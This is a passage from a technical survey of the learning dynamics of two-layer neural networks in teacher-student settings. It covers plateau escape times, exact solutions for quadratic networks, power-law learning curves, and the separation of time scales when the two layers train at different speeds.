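The noise thus adds s²/2r to the initial variance, which changes the escape time only logarithmically. For noiseless phase retrieval with N = 3,000 and η = 0.01, Rangriz's coefficients imply that noise shortens the escape by only about 1%. A student that starts at exactly zero overlap also escapes, because the noise moves it away from zero, but it takes roughly 30% longer.

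Arnaboldi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion numerically. They compared simulations at N = 3,000 with a stochastic equation that includes the noise, starting both from the same overlap. The stochastic equation reproduced the spread between runs, but including the noise hardly changed the typical escape time. The deterministic equation therefore predicts the delay well for k = 2 if it starts from an overlap of about 1/√N.

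### Wider students

Arnaboldi and colleagues also gave the student p hidden units, all of fixed length, and averaged their squared sums to form its output. The teacher still had one unit. At the best learning rate for each width, their formula gives a number of examples of about

(N/2)(1 + 1/p + 4/p² + σ²/2)

times a logarithm that depends only weakly on p. With noiseless labels, the factor in front of N times the logarithm is 3 for one unit, 1.25 for two, 0.75 for four and 0.5 for infinitely many. A wider student thus needs up to six times fewer examples, but the number still grows as N ln N. In simulations with N = 1,000 and 20 or 50 units, training the output weights as well left the escape time almost unchanged.

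*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, by Dario Bocchi and colleagues (2026), extends this to a teacher with p* units. The teacher's vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, its output is the average of its units' squared sums, and the lengths of the student's vectors are free. Let ρ be the p × p* matrix of student–teacher overlaps and Q the p × p matrix of student–student overlaps. With the full squared error as the loss, gradient flow gives

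dρ/dt = (4/p)[(g + 2/p*)ρ − (2/p)Qρ]

dQ/dt = (8/p)[gQ + (2/p*)ρρᵀ − (2/p)Q²],

where g = 1 − (Q₁₁ + … + Q_pp)/p.

Bocchi and colleagues had no explicit solution for the whole trajectory, so they integrated the equations numerically, including the η² terms. With six student units, three teacher units and η = 0.01, the integrated overlaps, lengths and errors closely matched the average of ten simulations with N = 10,000. The formulas below are for small η and describe separate phases of these curves.

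At first only the lengths change noticeably. If the overlaps between different vectors are negligible, each squared length approaches

Q̄ = p/(p + 2),

because the rate of change of Q_kk is then zero. In the example with p = 6 and p* = 3, students that start with length 1 reduce their error from 1 to 0.917 in this way, without learning anything about the teacher's directions. The error then stays on a plateau.

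Inserting Q̄ into the equations shows that, on the plateau, the overlaps with the teacher grow exponentially at the rate 8/(pp*), while the overlaps between student units decay at the rate 16/(p(p + 2)). (The paper's equations for the plateau give the second rate as growth, but its formula for the error there and its analysis of the loss surface both imply decay.) For p = p* = 1, the squared length is 1/3 and the growth rate is 8, in agreement with Rangriz.

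The student starts turning towards the teacher while the lengths of its vectors are still settling. In the equations, each overlap divided by the length of its student vector grows at a rate of 8/(pp*) during this first phase too. At this rate, an overlap of 0.01 in the example takes about 10 units of flow time to reach order one, or about 1,000 × N training examples at η = 0.01.

At the plateau, the loss surface is flat to second order in almost every direction. In the same example with N = 10,000, the student has 60,000 weights. The error curves downwards along 18 directions, one for each pair of student and teacher units, and upwards along 21. It is flat along the remaining 59,961.

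At a fixed learning rate, the growth rate 8/(pp*) would make wider students slower. This is an effect of the 1/p in the student's output, which shrinks the gradient for each unit. If η is proportional to p, the rate per example no longer depends on p. With time measured as t/p and random initial overlaps of variance 1/N, the average fraction by which the error has fallen is

(4/N) [exp(16t/(pp*)) − 1]/[1 + 2/p* − p/(p + 2)].

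Width now appears only in the denominator. For p* = 3 and N = 10,000, a 10% reduction takes t/p = 1.05 with three student units, 1.02 with six and 0.96 with infinitely many. The number of teacher units has a much larger effect, because the time is nearly proportional to p*. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies wide teachers whose units have different strengths and therefore different delays.

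At small η the learning rate only rescales time, so the choice of η proportional to p comes from numerical integration. For p* = 3, Bocchi and colleagues integrated the full equations at many learning rates, averaged over random starts, and recorded how many examples the student needed to halve its error. The best learning rate grew linearly with p. For one teacher unit and fixed lengths, the formula of Arnaboldi and colleagues gives the best learning rate analytically as p/(2 + 2/p + 8/p² + σ²), which becomes proportional to p for wide students. At small p it grows faster than linearly, which accounts for most of the sixfold saving.

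### Which perfect solution the student reaches

In the committee machine with error-function units, each student unit eventually copies one teacher unit. Quadratic units have no such preference. The student's output depends on its vectors only through the sum of the matrices J_kJ_kᵀ, which stays the same if we rotate the p vectors into one another. The student can therefore recover the space spanned by the teacher's vectors, but not the individual vectors. If p ≥ p*, it has zero error whenever

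J_k = √(p/p*) Σ_l S_kl B_l,

where S is any p × p* matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. These solutions form a continuous family with pp* − p*(p* + 1)/2 dimensions, or 12 for p = 6 and p* = 3.

Bocchi and colleagues found that the student reaches the member of this family closest to its initial weights. To identify that member, write the squared distance between the initial vectors and a perfect solution as

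constant − 2√(p/p*) tr(Sᵀρ₀),

where ρ₀ is the initial overlap matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The closest solution maximises the trace. If ρ₀ has the singular value decomposition UDVᵀ, the maximum is at

S = UVᵀ = ρ₀(ρ₀ᵀρ₀)^(−1/2).

This matrix keeps the directions in ρ₀ and sets all its singular values to 1.

It remains to show that training leads to this S. Suppose the student's vectors start perpendicular to one another with length 1, so that Q is the identity matrix. Now try a solution in which U and V stay fixed, ρ changes only through its singular values d_i, and Q remains diagonal in the basis given by U, with entries q_i. Every term in the two matrix equations keeps this form, which leaves

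dd_i/dt = (4/p)[g + 2/p* − 2q_i/p] d_i

dq_i/dt = (8/p)[g q_i + 2d_i²/p* − 2q_i²/p].

These equations are closed, and a differential equation of this kind has only one solution from a given start, so the trial solution is the actual one. The singular values change but stay positive, while U and V do not change. Hence

ρ(ρᵀρ)^(−1/2) = UVᵀ

is conserved throughout training. At zero error, ρ equals √(p/p*) S, so the final S must be UVᵀ, which is also the closest solution. Bocchi and colleagues assume that Q keeps this form and support the assumption with numerical evidence, but for gradient flow from a perpendicular start it follows from uniqueness.

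In the paper's numerical integration with p = 6, p* = 3 and η = 0.01, the entries of the conserved matrix stayed constant and the student ended at the predicted solution. Students with other random initial overlaps also reached zero error, but at different points in the family of solutions. The matrix is exactly conserved only if the vectors start out perpendicular, and random vectors are only approximately perpendicular. According to the paper, adding small initial overlaps between student units does not change the qualitative behavior.

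Surplus units affect the end of training more than its beginning. When p is larger than p*, p − p* directions in Q have no counterpart in the teacher, and d_i is zero for each of them. Near the solution, g is proportional to the remaining q_i, so the second equation reduces to dq_i/dt ∝ −q_i². These entries fall as 1/t and the error as 1/t², the same slow decay that duplicate units cause in the committee machine. With p = p*, the error decays exponentially.

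## Wide quadratic networks and power-law learning curves

Bocchi and colleagues had to integrate their equations for quadratic units numerically because the equation for every overlap contains a term g, the difference between the teacher's and the student's average output. If each unit outputs the square of its weighted sum minus the average of that square, g drops out, and the remaining equation has an exact solution for any number of units. With this solution, theorists can study teachers with very many units of different strengths. The student learns each teacher unit fairly suddenly, but the total error falls smoothly as a power of time, much as the error of large language models falls with data and computation.

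### An exact solution for centred units

Let the student's p weight vectors be the columns of an N × p matrix W, and let Z = WWᵀ. If we absorb constant factors into W, the student's output is ξᵀZξ − tr Z, where the trace tr Z is the average of ξᵀZξ. The teacher has p* perpendicular vectors B_j of length 1 with positive strengths λ_j, so its matrix is

Z* = Σ_j λ_j B_jB_jᵀ.

Let δ_i be the eigenvalues of Z − Z*. In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, the two outputs differ by the sum of δ_i(ξ_i² − 1). These terms are independent, and (ξ_i² − 1)² averages to 2, so the mean squared error is

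2 Σ_i δ_i² = 2‖Z − Z*‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The population risk is therefore a squared distance between two matrices. In suitable units of time, gradient flow gives dW/dt = (Z* − Z)W, and hence

dZ/dt = Z*Z + ZZ* − 2Z².

This is a matrix Riccati equation, meaning that it is quadratic in the unknown matrix.

Suppose first that Z has the same eigenvectors as Z*. Its eigenvalue z along B_j then obeys

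dz/dt = 2z(λ_j − z),

the same logistic equation as a mode in a two-layer linear network. From a small start z₀, it reaches half its final value at t = ln(λ_j/z₀ − 1)/(2λ_j).

For a general start W₀, the solution is

Z(t) = M(t) [I + 2∫₀ᵗ M(s)ᵀM(s) ds]^(−1) M(t)ᵀ, with M(t) = exp(Z*t) W₀.

Here I is the p × p identity matrix. The matrix exponential exp(Z*t) multiplies the part of each student vector along B_j by exp(λ_j t) and leaves the part outside the teacher's directions unchanged. M(t) is thus what the student's weight matrix would be if nothing limited its growth, and the inverse matrix limits that growth. The integral contains only exponentials, so it also has an explicit form. Computing Z at any time therefore requires inverting only one p × p matrix, without stepping through earlier times.

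### One extra term couples every direction

Without the centring, the mean squared error becomes

2‖Z − Z*‖² + [tr(Z − Z*)]²,

and dW/dt gains the term ½ tr(Z* − Z)W. A student whose average output is too low now enlarges its weights in every direction, including those the teacher does not use. Giving the student an output bias and always keeping it at its best value would remove the extra term again. A single parameter can therefore decide whether the standard solution applies.

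Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, studied the uncentred case. They credit the solution of the centred equation, also called Oja's flow, to Yan, Helmke and Moore (1994). With the trace term, Z(t) keeps the same form, but M(t) has an extra factor

c(t) = exp[½∫₀ᵗ tr(Z* − Z(s)) ds].

This factor depends on Z, so the formula is implicit. The matrix problem reduces to finding one unknown function of time, but the equation for that function generally has no closed-form solution.

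Even without a formula, one can prove that training succeeds. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, proved that gradient flow on the population risk recovers the teacher if the student has at least as many units as inputs. Martin and colleagues reduced this requirement to p ≥ p*, the weakest possible condition, because a student with fewer than p* units cannot represent the teacher. They proved that every local minimum of the risk is global, and that a student with continuously distributed random initial weights reaches a global minimum with probability one. If p* is below N, units beyond p* slow the final approach from exponential to 1/t², as surplus directions did in the previous section.

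The trace term also changes what a smaller student learns. If the teacher has strengths 3, 2 and 1 and the student has two units, a centred student ends with strengths 3 and 2. By Martin and colleagues' formula, an uncentred one ends with 3.25 and 2.25, because raising both strengths brings its average output closer to the teacher's, although it makes the student less accurate in those two directions.

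They also let p and p* grow in proportion to N, with the vectors in both networks initially perpendicular. The unknown function then approaches a deterministic limit, which they computed numerically and compared with gradient descent at increasing N. The normalised overlap between Z and Z* approaches √(p/p*) if p is below p*, and 1 otherwise. When they drew the vectors from a Gaussian distribution instead, the curves behaved similarly but seemed to approach a different limit. The recovery threshold therefore appears to depend less on the starting point than the trajectory does.

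### Adding up the steps

In their 2025 paper on quadratic networks, Ben Arous and colleagues return to centred units and give the teacher strengths λ_j = j^(−a), where a determines how quickly the strengths decrease. The number of teacher units grows as a power of N with exponent below 1, and the student starts from random vectors.

For now, suppose that the directions evolve separately. A random start has z₀ of order 1/N, so the student learns direction j at about t = ln N/(2λ_j). With the rescaled time T = 2t/ln N, the learning time is simply

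T = 1/λ_j = j^a.

The rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/(λ_j ln N) in the same units. As N grows, the rise becomes short compared with the wait, and each direction contributes a sudden step. But the steps sharpen slowly. At N = 10,000 the rise still lasts about half as long as the wait, so for a = 1 the steps overlap from about the third one onwards.

At time T, the student has learned the directions up to j = T^(1/a). The remaining error is the sum of λ_j² over the others. If a is above 1/2 and the teacher has very many units, we can replace the sum with an integral:

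Σ_{j > T^(1/a)} j^(−2a) ≈ T^(−(2a−1)/a)/(2a − 1).

The risk therefore falls as a power of time with exponent (2a − 1)/a, which is 1 when a = 1. Adding the terms directly for this case, we find that 5.8% of the error remains at T = 10 and 0.60% at T = 100. Ten times as much training thus reduces the error by a factor of 9.6, compared with the factor of 10 that the integral gives.

A student with p units can learn only the p strongest directions. The rest leave an error proportional to p^(−(2a−1)), and the risk in the limit of large N is, up to constant factors,

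T^(−(2a−1)/a) + p^(−(2a−1)).

The power law ends near T = p^a, when the student has used all its units. For a tenfold lower error, both the training time and the width must increase, by these factors:

| a | Exponent in time | Increase in time | Increase in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The exponent never exceeds 2, however quickly the strengths fall.

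Below a = 1/2, the sum of squared strengths keeps growing with the number of teacher units, so most of the error belongs to the many weak directions. Learning a fixed number of strong ones hardly matters. Let u = T/p*^a, so that the student learns the last direction at u = 1. The same counting then gives a remaining error of

1 − u^((1−2a)/a),

or 1 − (p/p*)^(1−2a) if the student's width stops it earlier. This curve bends in a different way from a decaying power law. For a = 1/4 it is 1 − u², which falls slowly at first and fastest at the end, and a student half as wide as the teacher keeps 29% of the error. At a = 0 all the directions are equally strong, and the error falls in one step. To reach a low error, the width must grow in proportion to p*, and in the paper's units the training time grows as p* ln N.

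### Directions that share student units

A random student violates the assumption of separate directions because each of its vectors overlaps slightly with every teacher direction. The directions therefore compete for the same units. The exact solution includes this competition, but it contains the inverse of a random matrix, which makes the learning times hard to read off.

Ben Arous and colleagues therefore follow a p* × p* matrix G. Its j-th diagonal entry is the squared length of the part of B_j that lies in the space spanned by the student's vectors, so it is 0 before the student has found that direction and 1 afterwards. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of teacher strengths, G obeys

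dG/dt = ΛG + GΛ − 2GΛG.

This is another Riccati equation, and it preserves order. We call one symmetric matrix larger than another if the first minus the second has no negative eigenvalues. If one starting matrix is larger than another, its solution stays larger. A diagonal starting matrix stays diagonal, and each diagonal entry follows a logistic curve.

The proof bounds the random initialization above and below by diagonal matrices, for which the solutions are explicit. The lower bound uses only the directions that the student has enough units to learn, because no positive diagonal matrix lies below G when p is smaller than p*. The two bounds differ by powers of ln N, but the learning time depends only on the logarithm of the initialization, so both give the same value of T in the limit. At realistic sizes, the difference in learning time may not be small. With N = 10⁶, changing the initialization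 by a factor of 100 shifts the learning time by a third.

The order holds between solutions, but not along a single one. In a numerical example with two teacher directions of strengths 2 and 1, the student's alignment with the weaker direction did not rise steadily. The trajectory is therefore not logistic, although simple logistic curves bound it.

### From gradient flow to fresh examples

The same exponents hold for online learning, with t replaced by the learning rate times the number of steps. A discrete step of the Riccati equation no longer preserves order, so Ben Arous and colleagues constructed a slightly different update that does, and used it to bound the actual update from above and below.

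When a > 1/2, the learning rate is about 1/N and the student needs about N examples, both up to powers of ln N. No method can learn from far fewer examples, and methods with fixed features need about N². When a < 1/2, the theorem requires about N p*^(1+a) examples. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that N p* examples, roughly the number of unknown weights in the teacher, would be enough.

These results are for a modified algorithm. It keeps the student's vectors perpendicular and of length 1 while learning the teacher's directions, then fits the strengths separately with about p² more examples, up to logarithmic factors. The authors conjecture that ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the same exponents. In their simulation with N = 3,200, 2,400 teacher units and a = 1, ordinary training also produced a power law.

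### Steps that depend on luck

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, derived the same exponent for even activation functions whose information exponent k is above 2. Their student starts with very small weights, and the length of each weight vector sets the strength of its unit's output. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, the squared overlap q between a student unit and a teacher direction initially obeys

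dq/dt = 8λ_j q², so that q(t) = 1/(1/q₀ − 8λ_j t).

The overlap rises sharply near t = 1/(8λ_j q₀). After 99% of this time, it has grown only 100-fold, to 0.01 if q₀ = 1/10,000. The step is therefore much sharper at finite N than for quadratic units.

The learning time is now inversely proportional to the initial overlap instead of depending on it logarithmically. Suppose a = 1 and the student units closest to directions 1 and 2 have q₀ = 3/N and q₀ = 8/N, respectively. Multiplying these by the strengths, 1 and 1/2, gives 3/N and 4/N, so the student learns the weaker direction first. In the quadratic case, it always learns the stronger direction first when N is large enough.

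Interactions between directions are easier to control here. Overlaps with other directions enter the equations at higher powers and are negligible while they are small. Once a student unit has matched a teacher unit, that part of the teacher drops out of the error and no longer attracts other units. Ren and colleagues prove that this happens without a separate training stage when the number of teacher units is at most a small power of N. A student needs about p ln p units to learn p directions, because each direction needs its own unit that starts close enough to it.

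Apart from the variation in q₀, the learning time is still proportional to 1/λ_j, so summing over the unlearned directions again gives the exponent (2a − 1)/a. Replacing ln N with N^(k/2−1) delays the whole curve without changing its slope.

The slope of the error against the number of examples also depends on how one chooses the learning rate. A fixed rate must be small enough for the weakest direction the student will ever learn. If one knows the number of examples n in advance, one can choose a larger rate that suits only the directions the student can learn from n examples. The largest rate suitable for direction j is proportional to λ_j, so learning that direction takes a number of examples proportional to 1/λ_j² = j^(2a), and the error falls as n^(−(2a−1)/(2a)). For a = 1, this is n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1) for a fixed rate. The student with the tuned rate still does at least as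 well for every n, because the steeper fixed-rate curve starts to fall much later.

The two terms in the risk also determine the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation, C, between width p and time T. If C is proportional to pT, the terms balance at T = p^a. The best width then grows as C^(1/(1+a)) and the error falls as C^(−(2a−1)/(1+a)), or C^(−1/3) for a = 0.8. Ren and colleagues tested this prediction with N = 2,048 and 1,024 teacher units, which is far more units than their theorem covers. The measured slope was slightly steeper than predicted, which they attribute to the finite number of terms in the sum.

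### Power laws from the inputs

A power law can also come from unequal input variances, rather than from a teacher with unequal strengths. In *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, Worschech and Rosenow (2024) give the teacher random weights of equal variance in all directions. The input variance takes L distinct values, which fall as l^(−(1+b)) with b > 0.

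As with a fixed data set, the equations for R and Q no longer close. They lead to overlaps weighted by ever higher powers of a matrix, here the input covariance matrix. But with L distinct variances, the L-th power of this matrix is a linear combination of lower powers, so the hierarchy of equations closes after L levels.

For a linear student at a small learning rate, the error is a weighted sum of exponentials. The student learns direction l after a time proportional to l^(1+b), and the unlearned directions contribute the sum of their variances. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

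ε ∝ α^(−b/(1+b)),

where α is again the number of examples divided by N. This agrees with Watanabe and colleagues' exponent for a single-layer student and a teacher with equal weights. The individual directions follow ordinary exponentials here, so a power law does not require sharp transitions. It needs only a wide range of learning times with the right share of the error at each.

Worschech and Rosenow also calculated when the power law begins and ends. For b = 1 and L = 256, it holds from time 1/(2ηv), where v is the largest input variance, to about 51,000 times that time. After that, the smallest variance controls the error, which decays exponentially. If only the n weights for the highest-variance inputs are trainable, the error levels off at a value proportional to n^(−b) as long as n is well below L. Simulations with the input spectrum of CIFAR-5M, for which b is about 0.3, matched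 the corresponding prediction.

In the committee machine with error-function units, unequal input variances change both the plateau and the final convergence. For large networks with many distinct variances, the time constant for escaping the plateau falls as 1/L, because the highest variance grows with L and speeds up specialisation. In simulations, the error of a student with 40 units followed the same power law after specialisation as that of the linear student. Because the derivation linearises the equations around the perfect solution, it explains the slope of the tail but not when the tail begins.

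### What a fitted slope leaves open

As a check, Ben Arous and colleagues computed error curves and fitted straight lines to them on logarithmic axes, choosing the fitting range by eye. They used 5,000 inputs, 2,400 teacher units and an activation function that combines the first two Hermite polynomials. The median slopes were −1.08 for a = 1 and −1.38 for a = 1.5, close to the predicted −1 and −1.33.

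Two such slopes do not determine how the exponent depends on the teacher. For example, the line (2a + 1)/3 equals (2a − 1)/a at a = 1 and a = 1.5, but gives 2.33 instead of 1.67 at a = 3 and 0.73 instead of 0.33 at a = 0.6. More runs would rule out the line, but explaining why the exponent cannot exceed 2 requires the sum over unlearned directions.

The fitted slope also depends on where one measures it. With a finite teacher and a = 1, the remaining error before the student runs out of units is proportional to 1/T − 1/p*. The local slope is then −1/(1 − T/p*), which is already −1.11 when the student has learned a tenth of the teacher's units. A fitted exponent slightly above 1 is therefore compatible with a true exponent of exactly 1.

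The slope also does not identify the cause. An exponent of 1/2 could come from quadratic units with a = 2/3, from the units of Ren and colleagues with a = 1 and a tuned learning rate, or from a linear student whose inputs have b = 1. Changing the student's size would distinguish the first case from the other two, because in the first case the final error falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of units. Fixing the learning rate would distinguish the second from the third.

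The range of the power law is just as hard to infer from a single curve. For a = 1, students with 32 and 512 quadratic units follow almost the same curve until T ≈ 32, where the smaller student's curve levels off. A fit to the data before that point would extrapolate the power law equally far for both students.

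## Two layers trained at different speeds

The steps in the previous section came from teacher units of different strengths. A teacher with a single hidden direction can also produce steps if the student has to learn the teacher's output function as well as its direction. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024) used a non-rigorous calculation and simulations to predict when these steps occur in a wide student whose second layer learns much faster than its first. In July 2026, Gerbelot and Mourrat proved the prediction for the first two steps and showed that the third does not work quite as predicted.

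### Two numbers for each unit

The teacher outputs φ(B·ξ), where B has length 1 and the student knows neither B nor the function φ. The student has p hidden units and outputs

(1/p) Σ_i a_i σ(J_i·ξ),

where the vectors J_i have length 1 and σ is a fixed activation function. Both layers follow gradient flow on the population risk, but the output weights a_i learn 1/ε times faster than the vectors J_i.

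In a wide student, the overlaps between student units carry no extra information. Apart from their components along B, the vectors J_i point in nearly independent random directions, so J_i·J_j is close to s_i s_j, where s_i = J_i·B. As N and p go to infinity, each unit therefore needs only two numbers, a and s. Let φ_k and σ_k be the Hermite coefficients of the two functions, and let ⟨·⟩ now denote an average over the student's units. Then

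ε da/dt = Σ_{k≥0} σ_k s^k e_k

ds/dt = a(1 − s²) Σ_{k≥1} k σ_k s^(k−1) e_k,

with e_k = φ_k − σ_k⟨a s^k⟩.

Here e_k is the part of the teacher's degree-k component that the student has not yet learned, and the population risk is ½ Σ e_k². Many units together can bring every e_k to zero even if each unit has only a small overlap with B, provided some output weights are large.

All overlaps start at zero when N is infinite, so at first ds/dt = aσ₁φ₁. If φ₁ is zero, the overlaps stay at zero, as they do for students with an information exponent of 2 or more. If some σ_k is zero, the student never learns the degree-k component. A ReLU student therefore never learns components of odd degree above 1, because its Hermite coefficients at those degrees are zero.

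### Solving one time scale at a time

Setting ε to zero does not give a useful approximation. It turns the first equation into an algebraic condition, and at the start, when every s is zero, that condition fixes only the average of the output weights. Problems like this, where the small parameter multiplies a derivative, belong to singular perturbation theory. (One can still choose to train without the output weights as variables. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) eliminates them, which leaves only the distribution of features to learn.)

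Berthier and colleagues used matched asymptotic expansion instead. On each time scale, they kept only the largest terms in ε and solved the equations that remained. They then used the late behavior of each solution to set the starting values for the next. The method assumes that the neglected terms stay negligible, so it is not a proof.

The first time scale is of order ε. The overlaps are still too small to matter, so only the k = 0 term remains, and

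⟨a⟩ = φ₀/σ₀ + (⟨a⟩₀ − φ₀/σ₀) exp(−σ₀²t/ε).

All output weights shift by the same amount until the student's average output is correct. The differences between them do not change.

These differences drive the next step. Let ã be a unit's deviation from the average output weight, and s̃ its deviation from the average overlap. While ⟨as⟩ is small,

ε dã/dt = σ₁φ₁ s̃ and ds̃/dt = σ₁φ₁ ã,

so that

ã = ã₀ cosh(σ₁φ₁t/√ε) and s̃ = √ε ã₀ sinh(σ₁φ₁t/√ε).

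This is the early growth of a mode in a two-layer linear network, with ã and s̃/√ε as the two weights. Their product grows as √ε exp(2σ₁φ₁t/√ε). If σ₁ and φ₁ are positive, it reaches order one at about

t₁ = √ε ln(1/ε)/(4σ₁φ₁).

By then a is of order ε^(−1/4) and s of order ε^(1/4). The learned fraction of the linear component follows the familiar S-shaped curve,

σ₁⟨as⟩/φ₁ = 1/{1 + [4φ₁/(σ₁v)] exp[−2σ₁φ₁(t − t₁)/√ε]},

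where v is the variance of the initial output weights.

For higher degrees, Berthier and colleagues replaced the expansion with a simpler model. They assumed that the student learns each component without interference from the earlier ones, which only set the starting sizes of a and s. For the quadratic component this leaves, at first,

ε da/dt = σ₂φ₂ s² and ds/dt = 2σ₂φ₂ as.

With b = s/√ε, both a and b start at order ε^(−1/4). The growth rate of a is proportional to b², and that of b is proportional to ab. As in a linear network with three weight matrices, the escape time is inversely proportional to the starting size, so it is of order ε^(1/4). For degree l, the same argument gives an escape time of order ε^(1/(2l)), with a transition of order ε^(1/(l+1)).

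They proved these two powers for the simplified model, subject to a condition on the starting signs and sizes of a and s. If no unit meets the condition, all the units become perpendicular to B and the student never learns the component. Berthier and colleagues expect suitable initial weights to avoid this, but that is part of the conjecture.

### The simulations behind the conjecture

They then integrated the reduced equations with Euler's method for a student with ten ReLU units and a quadratic teacher. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the student learned the constant, linear and quadratic components in order, with clear plateaus between them. At ε = 10⁻³, the phases were less distinct. Some units' weights and overlaps changed sign during training.

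To check the reduction to two numbers per unit, they trained the original network by gradient descent at ε = 1 and ε = 10⁻³. With ten units, its learning curves already had the right shape, and with 50 units they were much closer to those of the reduced equations. The proven bound is far looser, because it contains the factor exp[MT(1+T)²/ε²], where T is the training time and M depends on the problem. For T = 0.1, ε = 10⁻⁴ and M = 1, this factor is about e^(12,000,000).

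They did not observe the cubic step. ReLU units could not have learned a cubic component in any case, but there is also a more general difficulty, because the predicted times crowd together as the degree increases:

| Component | Power of ε | At ε = 10⁻⁴ | At ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹² |
| Linear | ε^(1/2) | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Quadratic | ε^(1/4) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Cubic | ε^(1/6) | 0.22 | 0.01 |
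| Degree 4 | ε^(1/8) | 0.32 | 0.03 |

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the linear time scale is 100 times longer than the constant one, the quadratic is 10 times longer than the linear, and the cubic is only 2.2 times longer than the quadratic. Making the cubic time scale 10 times longer than the quadratic requires ε = 10⁻¹². At ε = 10⁻⁴, the quadratic transition lasts about ε^(1/3) ≈ 0.05, half as long as the wait before it.

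If the conjecture holds, the order also affects how much data is needed. Berthier and colleagues proved that online learning would then reach any fixed small error with a number of examples proportional to N. Kernel methods need more than about N^l examples to learn a component of degree l. The difference arises because the linear component moves the student away from zero overlap without a long search. However, the constant of proportionality depends on ε, and the proof allows it to be enormous.

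### A proof for the first two components

Gerbelot and Mourrat started from the reduced equations for an infinitely wide student. They assumed that all Hermite coefficients of φ and σ are positive, which excludes the ReLU example above. Under this assumption, the student learns the constant component to a precision close to ε within a time of about

ε ln(1/ε)/σ₀².

The logarithm appears because the error decays exponentially and has to shrink to about ε. The results confirm the predicted time t₁ for the linear component, including the factor 1/(4σ₁φ₁). For any fixed fraction below 1 and any δ > 0, the student learns that fraction of the component within time (1 + δ)t₁ once ε is small enough. After a constant multiple of t₁, the unlearned fraction is ε^(1/4).

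The proof compares the student with an idealised one that has only the linear terms. In the idealised system, every ã and s̃ stays proportional to ã₀, with factors cosh θ and √ε sinh θ. A single equation determines θ:

dθ/dt = σ₁φ₁/√ε − (σ₁²v/2) sinh 2θ.

Gerbelot and Mourrat bound the solution of the idealised equation from above and below, which is enough for the proof, although the equation can also be solved exactly because e^(2θ) obeys a Riccati equation with constant coefficients. They then show that the actual solution stays inside a tube around the idealised one. The tube widens as the weights grow, but its width relative to the weights goes to zero as ε does.

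The time t₁ is exact only in the limit ε → 0, and it becomes accurate only when ε is extremely small. In the paper's simulations, σ has Hermite coefficients 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, φ has coefficients 1, 2 and 1, and the initial output weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the formula for the constant component gives 0.006, and t₁ is 0.023. According to the S-shaped curve, however, the student doesn't learn half of the linear component until t = 0.042. The extra delay is (√ε/2) ln 48. The ratio of t₁ to this delay grows only as ln(1/ε), so the delay falls below 10% of t₁ only when ε is below about 10⁻³⁴. The idealised solution includes this delay, so it is much more useful at ordinary values of ε than t₁ alone.

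### Earlier components still matter

For the quadratic component, the simplified model leaves out terms that are as large as those it keeps. At ε = 10⁻⁴, after the linear step, a is of order 10 and s of order 0.1. The remaining errors e₀ and e₁ are at most of order √ε = 0.01 and ε^(1/4) = 0.1. Leaving out the Hermite coefficients, the three largest terms in da/dt are then

e₀/ε ≈ 100, s e₁/ε ≈ 100 and s²/ε ≈ 100.

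The powers of ε match in the same way at every ε, so making ε smaller does not help.

The quadratic term raises every unit's output weight, since s² is never negative. Acting alone for a time of 0.1, it would raise the average output weight by about 10 and ruin the constant component. In the full equations, a small error e₀ appears and pulls the average back. This error hardly affects the risk, but it has a large effect on the weights because it is divided by ε.

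Gerbelot and Mourrat therefore replaced e₀/ε and the corresponding linear term with two time-dependent coefficients, chosen to keep ⟨a⟩ and ⟨as⟩ exactly constant. These coefficients act as Lagrange multipliers, the standard way to impose a constraint. Berthier and colleagues had used a Lagrange multiplier to preserve the constant component during the linear step, but not in their model for higher degrees.

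In simulations at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, the equations with only the quadratic terms blew up much too early. (With the coefficients above, they can be integrated by hand and blow up about 0.90 ε^(1/4) after the linear step.) The constrained equations followed the student much more closely, and the agreement improved as ε decreased.

The constraints also change which units learn. During the linear step, all deviations grow by the same factor. Afterwards, units with positive a and s reinforce their own growth, and larger ones grow faster. In the simulation at ε = 10⁻⁶, a small fraction of the units grew rapidly and began to learn the quadratic component. Their growth alone would have raised ⟨a⟩ and ⟨as⟩, but the weights of the remaining units shifted to compensate, so the student kept the constant and linear components.

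Gerbelot and Mourrat proved a limited result. Their equations leave out all components above degree 2 and replace e₂ with φ₂, so the quadratic push does not weaken as the student learns. In units where a and s are of order one, the constrained solution is accurate to order ε^(1/8), which is 0.32 at ε = 10⁻⁴. The result also holds only until the weights grow to a fixed multiple of the size they had after the linear step. Under the simplified model's scaling, a must grow from order ε^(−1/4) to order ε^(−1/3) for the student to learn the quadratic component, and this growth exceeds any fixed multiple as ε goes to zero.

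The theorem therefore covers the onset of quadratic learning in a truncated system. No one has yet proved that the full system learns the quadratic component, or any higher one, at the conjectured time.

### Why small ε is hard to simulate

Simulations cannot easily fill this gap, because the equations are stiff: a very fast process limits the step size long after it has stopped changing the solution noticeably. Here the fast process is the relaxation of the constant component at the rate σ₀²/ε. At each step Δt, Euler's method multiplies a small error in ⟨a⟩ by about

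1 − σ₀²Δt/ε.

If Δt is larger than 2ε/σ₀², this factor is below −1, and the error grows at every step while switching sign.

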